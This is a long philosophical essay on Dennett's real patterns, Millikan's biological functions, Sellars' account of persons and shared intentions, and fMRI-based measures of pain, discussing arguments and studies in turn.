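Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, rejects the assumption that beliefs must either be things in the head, as viruses are things in the body, or not exist at all. He compares them to centres of gravity. Cutting an object open will not reveal its centre of gravity, but engineers have to take it into account to stop what they build from falling over. He contrasts centres of gravity with his "lost sock center", a precisely defined but useless point at the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost.

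To explain the difference, Dennett prints rectangles of 900 dots. Each began as five black bars on a white background, and a program then changed some of the dots at random. Any such picture can be transmitted by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, and Dennett calls this list the bit map. If the program changed only a few dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Each exception takes about ten bits to locate, so a plain list of exceptions stops saving bits at around ninety exceptions, though more efficient codes can handle more. When so many dots have changed that the bars disappear, no description that mentions the bars is shorter than the bit map. Following Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, Dennett counts a pattern as real when some description of the dots is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody thinks of that description.

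A rough description may be better than an exact one. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, measures this with the sum

total length = length of the model + length of the corrections

and applies it to the string 0110111001101110. Repeating "01" eight times is a model only 2 bits long, but it gets 10 digits wrong, so at one bit per error the total is 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and makes 2 errors, for a total of 10. Copying the string takes 16. (Repeating "01101110" twice is better than all three, since it takes 8 bits and makes no errors.) Dennett adds that what counts as the best description also depends on how quickly people need an answer and how much a mistake would cost them. Two gamblers can both get rich by betting on the next dot, one with a crude pattern and many bets, the other with a subtle pattern and fewer.

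### A glider in four steps

Dennett's main example comes from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of them on or off. Time advances in ticks, and the only law of physics in this world is a rule that sets each cell's next state by how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. With any other number, it is off.

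A glider consists of five cells. Here # marks a cell that is on:

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At tick 0, the top cell and the left end of the bottom row each have one neighbour that is on, so they turn off. The other three cells have two or three and stay on. Two empty cells, one just above the left end of the row and one just below its middle, have exactly three, so they turn on. This produces the shape at tick 1. At each later tick, two cells again turn off and two turn on. By tick 4 the original shape is back, one cell down and one to the right.

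The cells only switch on and off. None of them has moved, and none has stayed on throughout the cycle. But anyone who treats the five cells as one moving thing can predict that after 400 ticks it will be 100 cells lower and 100 to the right. Getting this from the rule would require checking 22 cells at every tick (the five and all the cells next to them), or 8,800 checks in total.

Unlike the rule for cells, this description has exceptions. A glider keeps going only if nothing gets in its way, and another common configuration, an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides the possible disturbances to a glider into those that destroy it and those that don't. Knowing that gliders move diagonally isn't enough to tell which are which, so one has to go back to the cells. The description also omits the three other shapes that a glider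 takes as it moves.

Runestone Academy's *Realism* argues that gliders can be real without keeping the same cells, since hurricanes don't keep the same air and people don't keep the same matter. This removes one reason for doubting gliders but doesn't give a reason for believing in them. Dennett's reason for believing in them is that they simplify description and prediction.

Predicting a system's behaviour from its purposes can take far less calculation than tracking its parts. In principle, one could build a computer out of gliders and eaters in the Game of Life and have it play chess against itself. William Poundstone, whose book on the game Dennett draws on, estimated that such a machine would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Someone who realises that it is playing chess can often predict what happens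 next by working out the best move for White, without calculating any of the cells. Dennett thinks people do the same when they explain one another by beliefs and desires. It is easy to predict that someone will duck when a brick flies at him, but hopeless to work it out from the light that reaches his eyes and the chemistry of his nerves.

### A stricter test

A short description of some data can still be worthless. Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns* reports an example used by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain. The scans appeared to show activity, but only because a scanner makes so many measurements that a few will look significant by chance.

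James Ladyman and Don Ross, in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), tightened Dennett's criterion to exclude cases like this. They require a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that someone who has found it in some cases can use it to predict others. The salmon's brain activity fails this test because it wouldn't appear in the same places in the next dead fish. They also require that the pattern not be redundant. It must let us track something that other patterns couldn't track with as few resources, including the computing needed to reach a prediction. An "object" consisting of one glider and a motionless block a thousand cells away fails this second test. We can predict what it will do only by predicting the glider and the block separately, so the combined object is redundant and isn't real. The glider itself passes, because we would otherwise need thousands of counts to make the same prediction.

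McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that no such criterion works and that if any pattern in the data is real, all of them are. One can write any set of measurements as the sum of a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways. His example is sea level. The global data contain an ellipsoid some twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, caused by the Earth's rotation. They also contain broad hills and valleys caused by variations in gravity, with the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. Tides and currents leave smaller patterns.

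These examples show that one set of data can contain many real patterns at once, as Dennett would agree, but not that every pattern is real. Recording heights to the nearest metre over a range of twenty kilometres takes about fifteen bits per measurement. Once we subtract the ellipsoid, the remainders lie within a couple of hundred metres, and eight bits are enough. Subtracting a randomly chosen surface would leave remainders as large as before. McAllister is right that there is no sharp line, since reductions in length come in all sizes, but the difference between a large reduction and none is not arbitrary.

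Dennett gives an example in which beliefs seem to pass the stricter test. A restaurant puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its colour or lettering matters much less than changing what it says. Anyone who wants to predict the size of the crowd has to know what passers-by will take the sign to mean. Churchland is in effect betting that neuroscientists will find an easier way to make such predictions, though forty-five years after his article they still arrange to meet one another by saying what they intend to do. Neuroscientists will surely explain some of what folk psychologists dismiss as noise, but Dennett doubts that the extra accuracy would be worth the extra work.

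An example of Dennett's shows a drawback of his defence. Brown and Jones interpret the same woman, Ella, by slightly different sets of beliefs and desires. Both predict her well over the years, and each attributes his own failures to noise, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. Dennett thinks that in such a case there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs, and that even her suicide needn't show that Brown's was better. This hardly matters to someone betting on what she will do, but it matters to a friend who wants to do what she would want, because there may be no fact about what that is. Any interpretation that predicted people well would agree about most of what they want, but the exceptions may include some of the gravest cases.

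### What hearts are for

A glider in Conway's Game of Life has no purpose, so it can't malfunction, even when it is destroyed. A heart can malfunction, and one might wonder how anything in the scientific image could, since particles simply do what they do.

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan answered this in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sellars' views on how language maps the world influenced her. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping, which is part of why hearts exist today. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because it contributed nothing to survival or reproduction. A malformed heart that has never pumped still has the function of pumping, since it descends from hearts that did. Something can also have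 a function that it rarely performs. Very few sperm ever reach an egg, but enough did in the past to explain why sperm exist today.

Millikan extends the account to desires. Roughly, the mechanisms that produce desires survived because desires sometimes led to their own fulfilment, so a desire has the function of bringing about what is desired. This applies to new desires too. A honeybee's dance has the function of sending other bees to a particular patch of flowers, even if no bee has danced about that patch before, because the dancing mechanism survived by matching dances to places. Similarly, a person's desire to learn the cello has the function of bringing it about that she learns it, even if none of her ancestors had seen a cello.

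This account captures an important part of what people mean by having a purpose. It distinguishes what something is supposed to do from what it does, without requiring that anyone intended it to do anything. But a person's purpose can differ from a biological function. Sexual desire presumably persists because it led to children. A couple who use contraception are acting against that function, yet they aren't confused about their own purpose, and nothing in them is broken. Millikan can say that the couple's intention has its own function, which conflicts with that of the desire. This seems correct, but neither function then has priority over the other, and the history of natural selection doesn't explain why the couple's intention is the one that counts as *theirs*.

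A more extreme case is Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987), a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man that forms by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. It has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's account its heart has no function and it wants nothing, even when it asks for a glass of water. Millikan accepted this kind of result because she was offering a theory of what functions are in nature, not an analysis of the everyday concept. That aim is reasonable, but she thereby concedes that her account doesn't capture what people mean by "want", since most people would believe the creature wanted water and give it some.

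People also expect someone with a purpose to be able to give reasons for it, and perhaps to drop it if the reasons turn out to be bad. One can ask the couple why they don't want children, and their answer may change during the conversation. Nobody can reason with a heart, but in the original image one could have reasoned with the wind. This was part of what changed when people stopped thinking of the wind as a person.

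### Consent and promises

If wants and beliefs turned out not to exist, much of what people value would be affected. Two patients may have the same operation and the same recovery, though one agreed to it and the other thought she had agreed to something else. The surgeon wronged only the second, and the difference lies entirely in what the patients believed and wanted. The difference between a gift and a theft, or between a lie and a mistake, depends on similar facts.

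Promises also depend on intentions. Suppose a man promises to sit with a sick neighbour on Sunday, and does. All his movements would be the same if he had come in by accident and stayed because it was raining. The neighbour is grateful because he meant to come and did. If there are no intentions, he has neither kept his word nor broken it, and her gratitude is based on a mistake. She would still have had company and enjoyed it, so not everything of value would be lost.

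Churchland thinks people would still care about such things but would restate their standards in the terms of a mature neuroscience. In the most extreme of his imagined futures, artificial links connect people's brains directly. He estimates that the nerve fibers between the two halves of one brain can carry more than 200 million bits a second, while speech carries fewer than 500. People with such links would have no use for sentences, and their libraries would hold recordings of neural activity.

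The linked people could make promises only if they could still hold one another to something definite. A promise has a content that both people can identify later, so the neighbour can say, "You told me Sunday." If some state of their brains played that role, then by Sellars' reasoning it would be a promise, and promises would have survived, as germs did when they turned out to be bacilli. If nothing did, the linked people might still coordinate extremely well, but nobody could rely on another person's word once that person felt like doing something else, and this would be a loss even if none of them noticed it.

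A partial revision is more likely than either outcome. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine in their brains stop seeking food but still respond to sugar with the facial movements that normally accompany enjoyment. Wanting and liking, which people tend to treat as the same thing, seem to depend on different processes. Someone with an addiction may crave a drug that she no longer enjoys, and her doctors then have to ask whether giving her what she wants would do her any good.

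## Persons and the shared intentions that make norms

Even if neuroscientists fully explained wanting and liking, those doctors would still have to decide what they ought to do for their patient. Sellars takes up duties and decisions in the last few pages of *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*. By then he has argued that thoughts may be brain processes and has suggested how physicists might find room for sensations. He still has to account for people as beings who face standards, such as the rules of logic or the duty to keep a promise, that often conflict with what they want. He does this very briefly and remarks that a proper defence would fill a book. His argument goes roughly as follows:

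1. Someone might hope to define everything we say about persons in scientific terms, as biochemists could in principle define their terms in those of atomic physics.
2. The familiar objection is that persons choose between real alternatives, while physical systems only follow laws. Sellars thinks that a defender of the definitions could answer this.
3. The definitions fail for a different reason, which is strictly logical. When we say that a man wanted to do one thing, thought it his duty to do another and had to do a third, we describe him, but we also do something more.
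4. To think of a being as a person is to think that it and we have rights and duties towards each other.
5. More fundamentally, it is to think of that being and oneself as members of a community, which is a group whose members each think of themselves as belonging to it.
6. The principles of a community, which determine what is right or wrong there, are its most general shared intentions about how its members are to behave.
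7. So to recognise a person, one must have thoughts of the form "We shall do A in circumstances C". Someone who has such a thought is rehearsing an intention, not classifying or explaining anything.
8. Scientific definitions only give us more ways of saying what is the case, so they can't replace these thoughts. But the thoughts don't compete with scientific descriptions either. We therefore need to join the framework of persons to the scientific image, and there is nothing to reconcile.

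Sellars believes that someone could prove the claim in step 3 conclusively. He doesn't attempt it himself, and offers the later steps as clues.

### Predictable but not forced

Suppose a woman finds a wallet and returns it, just as her friends expected. Sellars would say that she acted in character, because people who knew what she had done before, and how she saw the situation, could have predicted it. A child who has burnt his hand avoids the fire just as predictably, but this doesn't express his character. Sellars uses "nature" for everything that anyone could predict about a person from any evidence, including the state of her nerves. If determinism is true, everything the woman has ever done expresses her nature, but her first action can't have expressed her character, because there was no past conduct to predict it from.

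She also returned the wallet without anyone causing her to, in the original sense of one person making another do something. A thief with a knife might have caused her to hand it over. Even if every event is predictable from enough information, as determinists claim, it doesn't follow that people always act under compulsion. Sellars denies that "she could have kept the wallet" means that her body, starting from exactly the same physical state, might have moved differently. He expects a definition of the claim to be extraordinarily complex, but he sees no reason why there couldn't be one.

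This clears up a confusion between prediction and compulsion, but an opponent who doesn't confuse the two can agree that nobody forced the woman and still say that she deserves no credit for her action if events before her birth made it inevitable. Sellars doesn't answer this objection in the essay, though he is confident that someone could. His main conclusion doesn't depend on an answer. Dorato thinks the ability to do otherwise is Sellars' most important reason for refusing to reduce persons to physical systems, but Sellars presents it as other people's objection and then says the reduction fails for a different reason.

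### "We shall" and "I shall"

Sellars reserves the word "shall" for expressing intentions. In ordinary English, "I shall eat a light dinner" could also be a prediction by someone who knows her cupboards are nearly bare. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates the difference between intention and prediction with a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the man brings home margarine when butter was on his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective wrote down butter, the mistake is in the detective's notes.

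Intentions can still follow from one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars' main rule in *Science and Metaphysics* (1968) is

"Shall (A)" implies "Shall (B)" if and only if "A" implies "B".

An ideally rational person would intend whatever her intentions imply, just as she would believe whatever her beliefs imply. Sellars writes an intention to stay away as "Shall [I will not go]", with all the logic inside the brackets. "Not shall [I will go]" is nonsense on this account, because a person can report that she has no intention of going but can't express an intention she doesn't have. Facts also go inside the brackets, so someone deciding between two jobs adds what she knows about each until she is choosing between whole courses of life.

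So far, this leaves the final choice to the individual. Sellars considers the sentence "If Harry wants his inheritance now, he ought to kill his father." Harry does want it, yet nobody concludes that he ought to kill his father. This "ought" concerns only how Harry's intentions fit together, and Sellars calls it logical advice. A moral "ought" has to be reasonable for everyone. An intention to benefit all people impartially comes close, but each benevolent person has it separately, and it gives no reason to someone who isn't benevolent.

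Sellars therefore needs intentions that people have as members of a group. In a footnote to the 1962 essay, he says that community intentions are not just private intentions that everybody has. Everyone at a bus stop may intend to board the bus without intending anything together. A person can also share an intention with a group when she wouldn't form it on her own behalf. An American may intend, as a citizen, that the winner of an election take office, even though the prospect horrifies her. But shared and private intentions are connected. A man who keeps saying "We feed the hungry here" doesn't really share that intention if he always leaves the feeding to others.

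Sellars proposes as the basic moral principle the shared intention that "our welfare is maximized". He thinks its authority rests on more than wide acceptance, because people form a community by thinking of one another as "one of us" and willing the common good as members. This argument is plausible if the common good can take various forms, but it gives no particular support to maximising, since a community could just as well intend that nobody go hungry and care less about raising total welfare.

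### Feeding the hungry

In the essay's closing lines, Sellars suggests that we describe the actions we intend, and the circumstances in which we intend them, in scientific terms. He doesn't give an example, but "We shall feed the hungry" is easy to restate. For adults it might become:

We shall [see to it that anyone whose body mass index is below 18.5 because they have eaten too little for too long gets at least 2,100 kilocalories a day].

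Doctors commonly use 18.5 as the limit below which an adult is underweight, and relief agencies plan rations around 2,100 kilocalories. A biochemist could restate the contents of the brackets in terms of glucose and fatty acids, and a physicist might one day go further. If C stands for the condition and A for the food, members of the community can then reason like this:

- We shall [see to it that anyone in condition C receives A].
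- The man at the gate is in condition C.
- So we shall [see to it that he receives A].

A doctor can establish the middle line with a scale and a tape measure, but she cannot establish either of the other two by measurement.

"We shall" can't be translated into a description of the community, because a person can accept any such description without sharing the intention. Suppose the description is that most members have brain states that lead them to give food to people in condition C. A visiting anthropologist could accept this, keep her food to herself and be perfectly consistent. But a member who sincerely thinks "We shall feed the hungry" and then walks past the man at the gate with a full basket fails by his own standard. A longer description wouldn't help, because the anthropologist could accept that too. This is probably close to the proof that Sellars had in mind. It doesn't show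 that having an intention involves anything beyond a brain in a certain state, and Sellars didn't think it did.

The restatement has practical value. People who have starved for a long time can die if they suddenly eat a lot, because rising insulin moves phosphate from the blood into the cells, and the heart may fail. Doctors therefore start with small amounts. Anyone who learns this and shares the intention to feed the hungry will intend to start slowly. Physiology can change what members of the community do, even though their intention to feed the hungry didn't come from it.

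It can also mislead them. A prisoner on hunger strike will eventually meet condition C, and guards who force a tube into his stomach can deliver the 2,100 kilocalories. Most people who intend to feed the hungry would say that they never meant this. Someone could add to the brackets that the person is willing to eat, and if Sellars is right about thoughts, even willingness may be describable in terms of brain processes. But the members had to compare the first version with what they intended to see that it was wrong, because no instrument would have shown it.

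Several commentators find it unclear what "joining" the images involves. The hunger example suggests something modest: we put scientific descriptions inside the brackets and leave "we shall" outside. Christias, in *Normativity, Lifeworld, and Science in Sellars' Synoptic Vision*, expects a more radical change, in which scientific knowledge enters into perception itself and makes us a new kind of person, at least as different from us as we are from people who thought that everything was a person. He adds that this could bring greater freedom but also new forms of enslavement. A doctor who sees danger in a full plate set before a starving man may already perceive a little like this. But her training changed what she notices, and she could have had the same training without caring whether the man lived.

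### Complete without us?

Sellars introduces the scientific image as potentially the whole truth about its subject, but concludes that we must enrich it with the language of intentions. deVries (2012), in *Ontology and the Completeness of Sellars's Two Images*, argues that these claims conflict. The manifest image already contains this language, so if the scientific image needs it too, the two images share an essential part and aren't the separate and complete pictures that Sellars describes.

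The missing part is hard to supply from outside because it is in the first person. If a man blunders, others can say that he intends to put things right, but only he can express the intention by saying "I'll put it right". The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but he didn't fix the bag until he thought "I am making a mess."

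Sellars takes a true statement to be one that the rules of the language make it correct to assert, so "One ought to treat all people with respect" can be as true as a statement about diamonds. As deVries points out, this means Sellars can't avoid the objection by denying that claims about what we ought to do are ever true, which would have left them out of the whole truth.

Sellars has a better defence, based on an idea from Kant. An anthropologist can report that villagers call a mountain sacred without calling it sacred herself. In the same way, a scientist could report that certain organisms say "I" and treat one another as persons without counting persons among the basic things in the world. Sellars concludes that persons may really be bundles of simpler things, even though the concept of a person isn't the concept of a bundle. deVries replies that describing is something persons do.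 The scientific image could not exist unless researchers held one another to standards of experimental design and inference, gave credit for ideas and assigned blame for misconduct.

This shows that science depends on people who share intentions, but not that a finished scientific description would be incomplete. A cartographer needs colleagues and instruments, but her map of the district may be complete without showing them. Sellars can still claim that science is complete if he limits the claim to "the dimension of describing and explaining the world", as he did in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He then has to give up the claim that the scientific image could be the whole truth, but his conclusion about persons doesn't depend on that stronger claim.

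deVries goes further and asks why the things we must recognise in order to describe the world should count as more real than those we must recognise in order to act in it. Someone deciding what he owes his neighbour certainly has to treat her as a person. It doesn't follow that she contains anything that a biologist would have to add to a list of her parts.

Hicks (2020), in *Wilfrid Sellars and the task of philosophy*, finds a different problem. Sellars thought science could accommodate thoughts because we conceive of them by their roles. But he also held that when we call a state knowledge, we not only describe it but also place it among things that people can justify. If persons need special treatment for this sort of reason, thoughts seem to need it too, and then it is unclear what Sellars' account of thoughts by their roles achieved.

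The trouble is that "role" can mean either how something normally behaves or how it should behave. An observer could record every move two chess players make and find the pattern in them, including the times when one player moves a rook diagonally and the other doesn't notice. The record wouldn't show which moves were legal. A neuroscientist could likewise find the brain processes that normally follow one another as beliefs do, but would need a standard of reasoning to say which beliefs were justified. So Sellars was right that identifying thoughts with brain processes would leave no quality unexplained, but it would still leave the standards unexplained, and for those he needs the shared intentions he introduces later.

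Dorato doubts that standards are irreducible. He suggests that facts can explain why scientists prefer accurate and simple hypotheses, since such hypotheses succeed more often. Moral norms might similarly descend from the cooperation that helped groups of our ancestors survive. He thinks Sellars should welcome this, since norms with no basis in facts would be harder to join to the scientific image. But only people who intend to succeed have a reason to value accuracy for the success it brings, so the explanation still presupposes an intention. Dorato grants that explaining how a norm arose doesn't justify it. A historian might trace the custom of feeding strangers to an ancient advantage in trade, but the people who follow it would still have to decide whether to keep it now that the advantage is gone.

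### What his followers kept

Sellars' followers have tended to develop one half of his view and neglect the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Richard Rorty, John McDowell and Robert Brandom as "left-wing" Sellarsians, who emphasise that norms are social and irreducible. Brandom explains even ordinary descriptive concepts by the commitments that speakers undertake and hold one another to. The "right-wing" Sellarsians, including Jay Rosenberg, Ruth Millikan and the Churchlands, emphasise his realism about what science postulates. Rosenberg, a student of Sellars, called his book on him *Fusing the Images* (2007).

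Each group has trouble with something the other can explain. If norms are only a matter between speakers, it is hard to see why discoveries about the brain should disturb our understanding of ourselves, yet the separation of wanting from liking has begun to do so. Millikan's appeal to evolutionary history doesn't settle which of two conflicting purposes a person ought to act on. The hunger example suggests keeping both accounts, since members of the community need physiology to find out whom to feed and how, and they need to agree on what they are trying to do.

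The philosopher Huw Price thinks the problem looks harder than it is because philosophers assume that every statement describes something. They then search the physical world for what moral statements describe, and fail to find it. deVries mentions Price's list of topics that cause this difficulty, the four Ms: morality, modality, meaning and the mental. Price's remedy is to separate two things that people call representation. A fuel gauge represents in that its needle varies with the amount of fuel in the tank. A sentence can also represent in that people deny it and draw conclusions from it. "We ought to feed the hungry" represents in this second way, which doesn't require it to vary with anything as a gauge does.

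This explains how moral statements can be part of serious argument without reporting moral objects, and it fits Sellars' view that people do more than describe. But someone may say, "If we ought to feed the hungry, we ought to stop exporting grain", without intending to do either, so the sentence can't simply express an intention. Sellars' rule for "shall" suggests an answer, because it concerns which intentions follow from which, and a person can know that one intention implies another without having either. The speaker is claiming that the first intention implies the second, and economists can help decide whether she is right.

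If our principles are the intentions we share, it matters a great deal who "we" are, but Price says little about which people have to agree.

### Who "we" are

For Sellars, the largest community a person belongs to is everyone she can have a meaningful conversation with. It was once the tribe, it is now "(almost)" the brotherhood of man, and it could become a republic of all rational beings. He says that recognising a dolphin or a Martian as a person means thinking of it and oneself as members of the same community. A Martian that kept its promises and complained when we broke ours would qualify, whatever it was made of. To decide whether dolphins qualify, we would have to find out how much they can say.

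Infants can't hold conversations, but Sellars allows for potential members of the community as well as actual ones, which covers most infants. Still, membership seems to come by degrees. In experiments that Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello published in 2008, an adult taught young children a simple game, and a puppet then played it wrongly. Three-year-olds often protested and told the puppet how to play, while two-year-olds did so less clearly. This supports Dorato's doubts about a sudden leap into a life governed by norms, at least for individual children. He also wonders whether what an animal perceives justifies, in some weak sense, its flight from a predator. Sellars can accept such intermediate cases, since a shared intention may start as little more than a three-year-old insisting on how to play a game.

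Potential membership doesn't cover a hen, or a woman in the last stages of dementia who will never again discuss anything. But a community's intentions can protect beings who don't share them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Sellars distinguished what someone ought to do from what ought to be the case. For example, a dog ought to come when its owner calls. The dog doesn't have to know this, but its owner infers that she ought to train it. Similarly, members can think "We shall see that no animal starves on our farms", which gives the farmers duties. The weakness is that the hen's protection depends on what the members happen to intend, so if they all stopped caring, none of them would be breaking a shared principle.

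The same worry is sharper when communities conflict. Suppose one village feeds any hungry stranger and another feeds only its own people. When a famine comes, each village says "we shall" and neither misdescribes anything, but a single store of grain can't satisfy both intentions. Sellars wanted to show that all rational beings already belong to one moral community. He thought he could if two claims held. The first is that anyone who thinks of herself as rational thereby accepts standards of reasoning that apply to all rational beings. The second is that people who share an intention to help one another reason well must also intend one another's welfare in general. He found the first claim plausible but had no argument for the second.

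The second claim is doubtful. People who depend on one another to check their reasoning have a motive to keep one another alive and fed, because starving people are worse at spotting errors. But they lose this motive to help someone once she is too ill to contribute, which is when she needs help most.

In "Was Sellars an Error Theorist?" (2016), Peter Olen and Stephen Turner object that Sellars gives us "a standard in a community not of this world". An error theorist thinks that moral claims aim at truth but are all false. If moral principles are the shared intentions of a community of all rational beings, and no such community exists, there seem to be no moral principles. The objection is strong against the universal version of Sellars' view. It is weaker against his view of existing communities, because a group exists partly because its members think of themselves as a group, and the members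 of many groups plainly do. For example, neighbours who agree to feed anyone who knocks have a principle, even if nobody outside their street shares it.

Hicks's reading of the essay makes the missing argument less embarrassing. Early on, Sellars says that the unity of the philosopher's picture is "a task rather than an initial datum". Hicks takes this as the essay's main point, aimed at philosophers who assume that our ways of understanding the world already fit together. He thinks the closing pages contain a similar warning to moral theorists who assume that humanity is already a single "we". The reading fits the cautious "(almost)". In *Science and Metaphysics*, Sellars also remarks on how people have moved from calling a being "it" to counting it among "them", and then to including it in one community with themselves.

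Rorty accepted the task but gave up on the proof. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989) he adopts Sellars' account of shared intentions and argues that "we" has the most force when it refers to a group smaller than the human race. People enlarge that group by coming to see strangers as similar to themselves, often through novels and journalism. This is a fair description of how many people change, but it gives no grounds for holding someone who hasn't changed accountable.

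Sometimes there is an argument that such a person should accept. In a speech of 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, pointed out that a black man in Virginia could be sentenced to death for seventy-two crimes, and a white man for only two of them. By punishing enslaved people, he argued, slaveholders had already admitted that they were responsible beings. The slaveholders had in effect been saying "we shall not steal" to people they denied every right. Douglass could therefore appeal to an intention the slaveholders already had, without a proof about all rational beings. His argument works because slaveholders blamed the people they enslaved. It doesn't extend to a hen, since nobody blames her, so anyone who believes that we owe her something has to appeal to a different fact about her, most obviously that she can feel pain.

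## Pain and its measurement in the brain

In 1979 the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defined pain as an unpleasant experience associated with tissue damage "or described in terms of such damage". This remained the standard medical definition until 2020, and it made the inability of hens and newborns to describe pain look like a serious obstacle. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr et al., 2020) explains how a task force of 14 people spent about two years on a replacement. They settled on "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ...". The word "resembling" covers amputees who feel burning in a missing foot. It also allows for pain in hens, whose experience could resemble ours even though they can't describe it.

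Six notes accompany the definition. One distinguishes pain from nociception, the nervous system's activity in response to a harmful stimulus, and adds that activity in sensory neurons alone isn't enough to infer pain. Another reads, "A person's report of an experience as pain should be respected." The draft wording was "accepted as such and respected". Raja and colleagues don't explain why the task force dropped "accepted as such", though some commenters on the draft had mentioned patients who pretend to be in pain. A doctor can doubt a report while still respecting it and looking hard for a cause.

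The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, whom the task force consulted, complained that the 1979 definition confused what pain is with how to tell whether someone is in pain. The distinction matters because pain is perhaps the clearest example of something people care about for the way it feels. A brain scan might help a doctor tell that a patient is in pain without showing what is bad about it.

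### A signature of painful heat

If sensations are brain processes, or at least always accompany them, a brain scan might show who is in pain. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) tried to build a test for pain by scanning 114 healthy volunteers with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity.

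In the first of four studies, 20 people lay in the scanner while a device heated their left forearms for ten seconds at a time. The temperature ranged from a harmless 41°C or so to about 47°C, and the volunteers rated what they felt on a nine-point scale. The researchers took the brain regions that earlier work had linked to pain and divided them into small blocks, or voxels. A computer then looked for the weights that best predicted the ratings. To score a new scan, one multiplies the activity *a* in each voxel by that voxel's weight *w* and adds up the results:

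signature response = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

To check the method, the researchers computed the weights from 19 people, predicted the ratings of the twentieth, and repeated this for each person in turn. The predictions were wrong by about one point on average. The ratings were the computer's only information about who was in pain.

The other three studies tested the same weights on new people. For each comparison, the researchers set a threshold and counted a response above it as pain.

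| Study | People | Comparison | Painful cases above threshold | Painless cases below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | painful heat and warmth | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 33 | painful and painless heat, different scanner | 93% | 93% |
| 3 | 40 | painful heat and warmth | 85% | 78% |
| 3 | 40 | painful heat and a photograph of an ex-partner | 85% | 73% |
| 4 | 21 | painful heat and warmth, before a painkiller | 90% | 81% |

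The volunteers in the third study had recently been through a painful break-up. Looking at the ex-partner activates many of the same brain regions as a burn, which made this a hard test for the signature, and the response crossed the threshold in about a quarter of the volunteers. In the fourth study, the opioid remifentanil cut the response by 53%, whether or not people knew they were getting it.

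Wager and colleagues did better when they compared two scans of one person to judge which showed more pain, and they were right every time in the first two studies. But a doctor who wants to know whether a patient with a bad back is in pain may have no pain-free scan for comparison. The researchers wrote that they hadn't validated the signature for patients' pain, and that a low response couldn't rule out pain that arises in the brain in an unusual way.

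Later tests support this caution. *Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants* (2025) tested heat and pressure at three matched levels of rated pain. The signature responded differently to the two, and most strongly to the most painful heat, so the same rating can go with different responses. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (2025) found that the signature also predicted how sensitive different people are to pain, but it seemed to generalise less well than the paper's own model, especially to groups that included older people and patients with chronic pain. This comparison somewhat favours the new model, because Wager's group designed the signature to follow changes within one person, but doctors would most want to test these older people and patients.

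### When the scan and the person disagree

Two studies are more telling because people's ratings changed while the signature response did not. In *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* (2015), volunteers tried to make painful heat feel better or worse by thinking about it differently. The heat affected both their ratings and the signature response, while the mental effort affected only their ratings. In *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* (2024), 392 people received a sham treatment and reported less pain, but the signature response didn't fall. The ratings and the signature may not be completely separate, since the 2025 comparison of models found that the signature predicted, to some extent, who would get more relief from a placebo.

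The placebo result could mean that the pain went down and the signature didn't detect the change, or that the pain stayed the same and people rated it lower, perhaps to please the researchers. We can't use the signature to decide between these explanations, because the main reason to think it measures pain is that it agrees with ratings. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* (Woo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) describes a second signature, built for the part of people's pain that nociception doesn't explain, and the placebo did lower that one. This favours the first explanation, but only modestly, since the second signature was also built from ratings.

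People can sometimes use a measure to correct the standard they first checked it against. They once set their clocks by the sun, and astronomers later used better clocks to show that solar days vary in length. This worked because good clocks agreed with one another and with a theory of how the Earth moves. No theory of pain yet supports brain scans in this way. Pain also differs because the feeling a patient reports is what doctors want to know about, while the sun was only a guide to the time.

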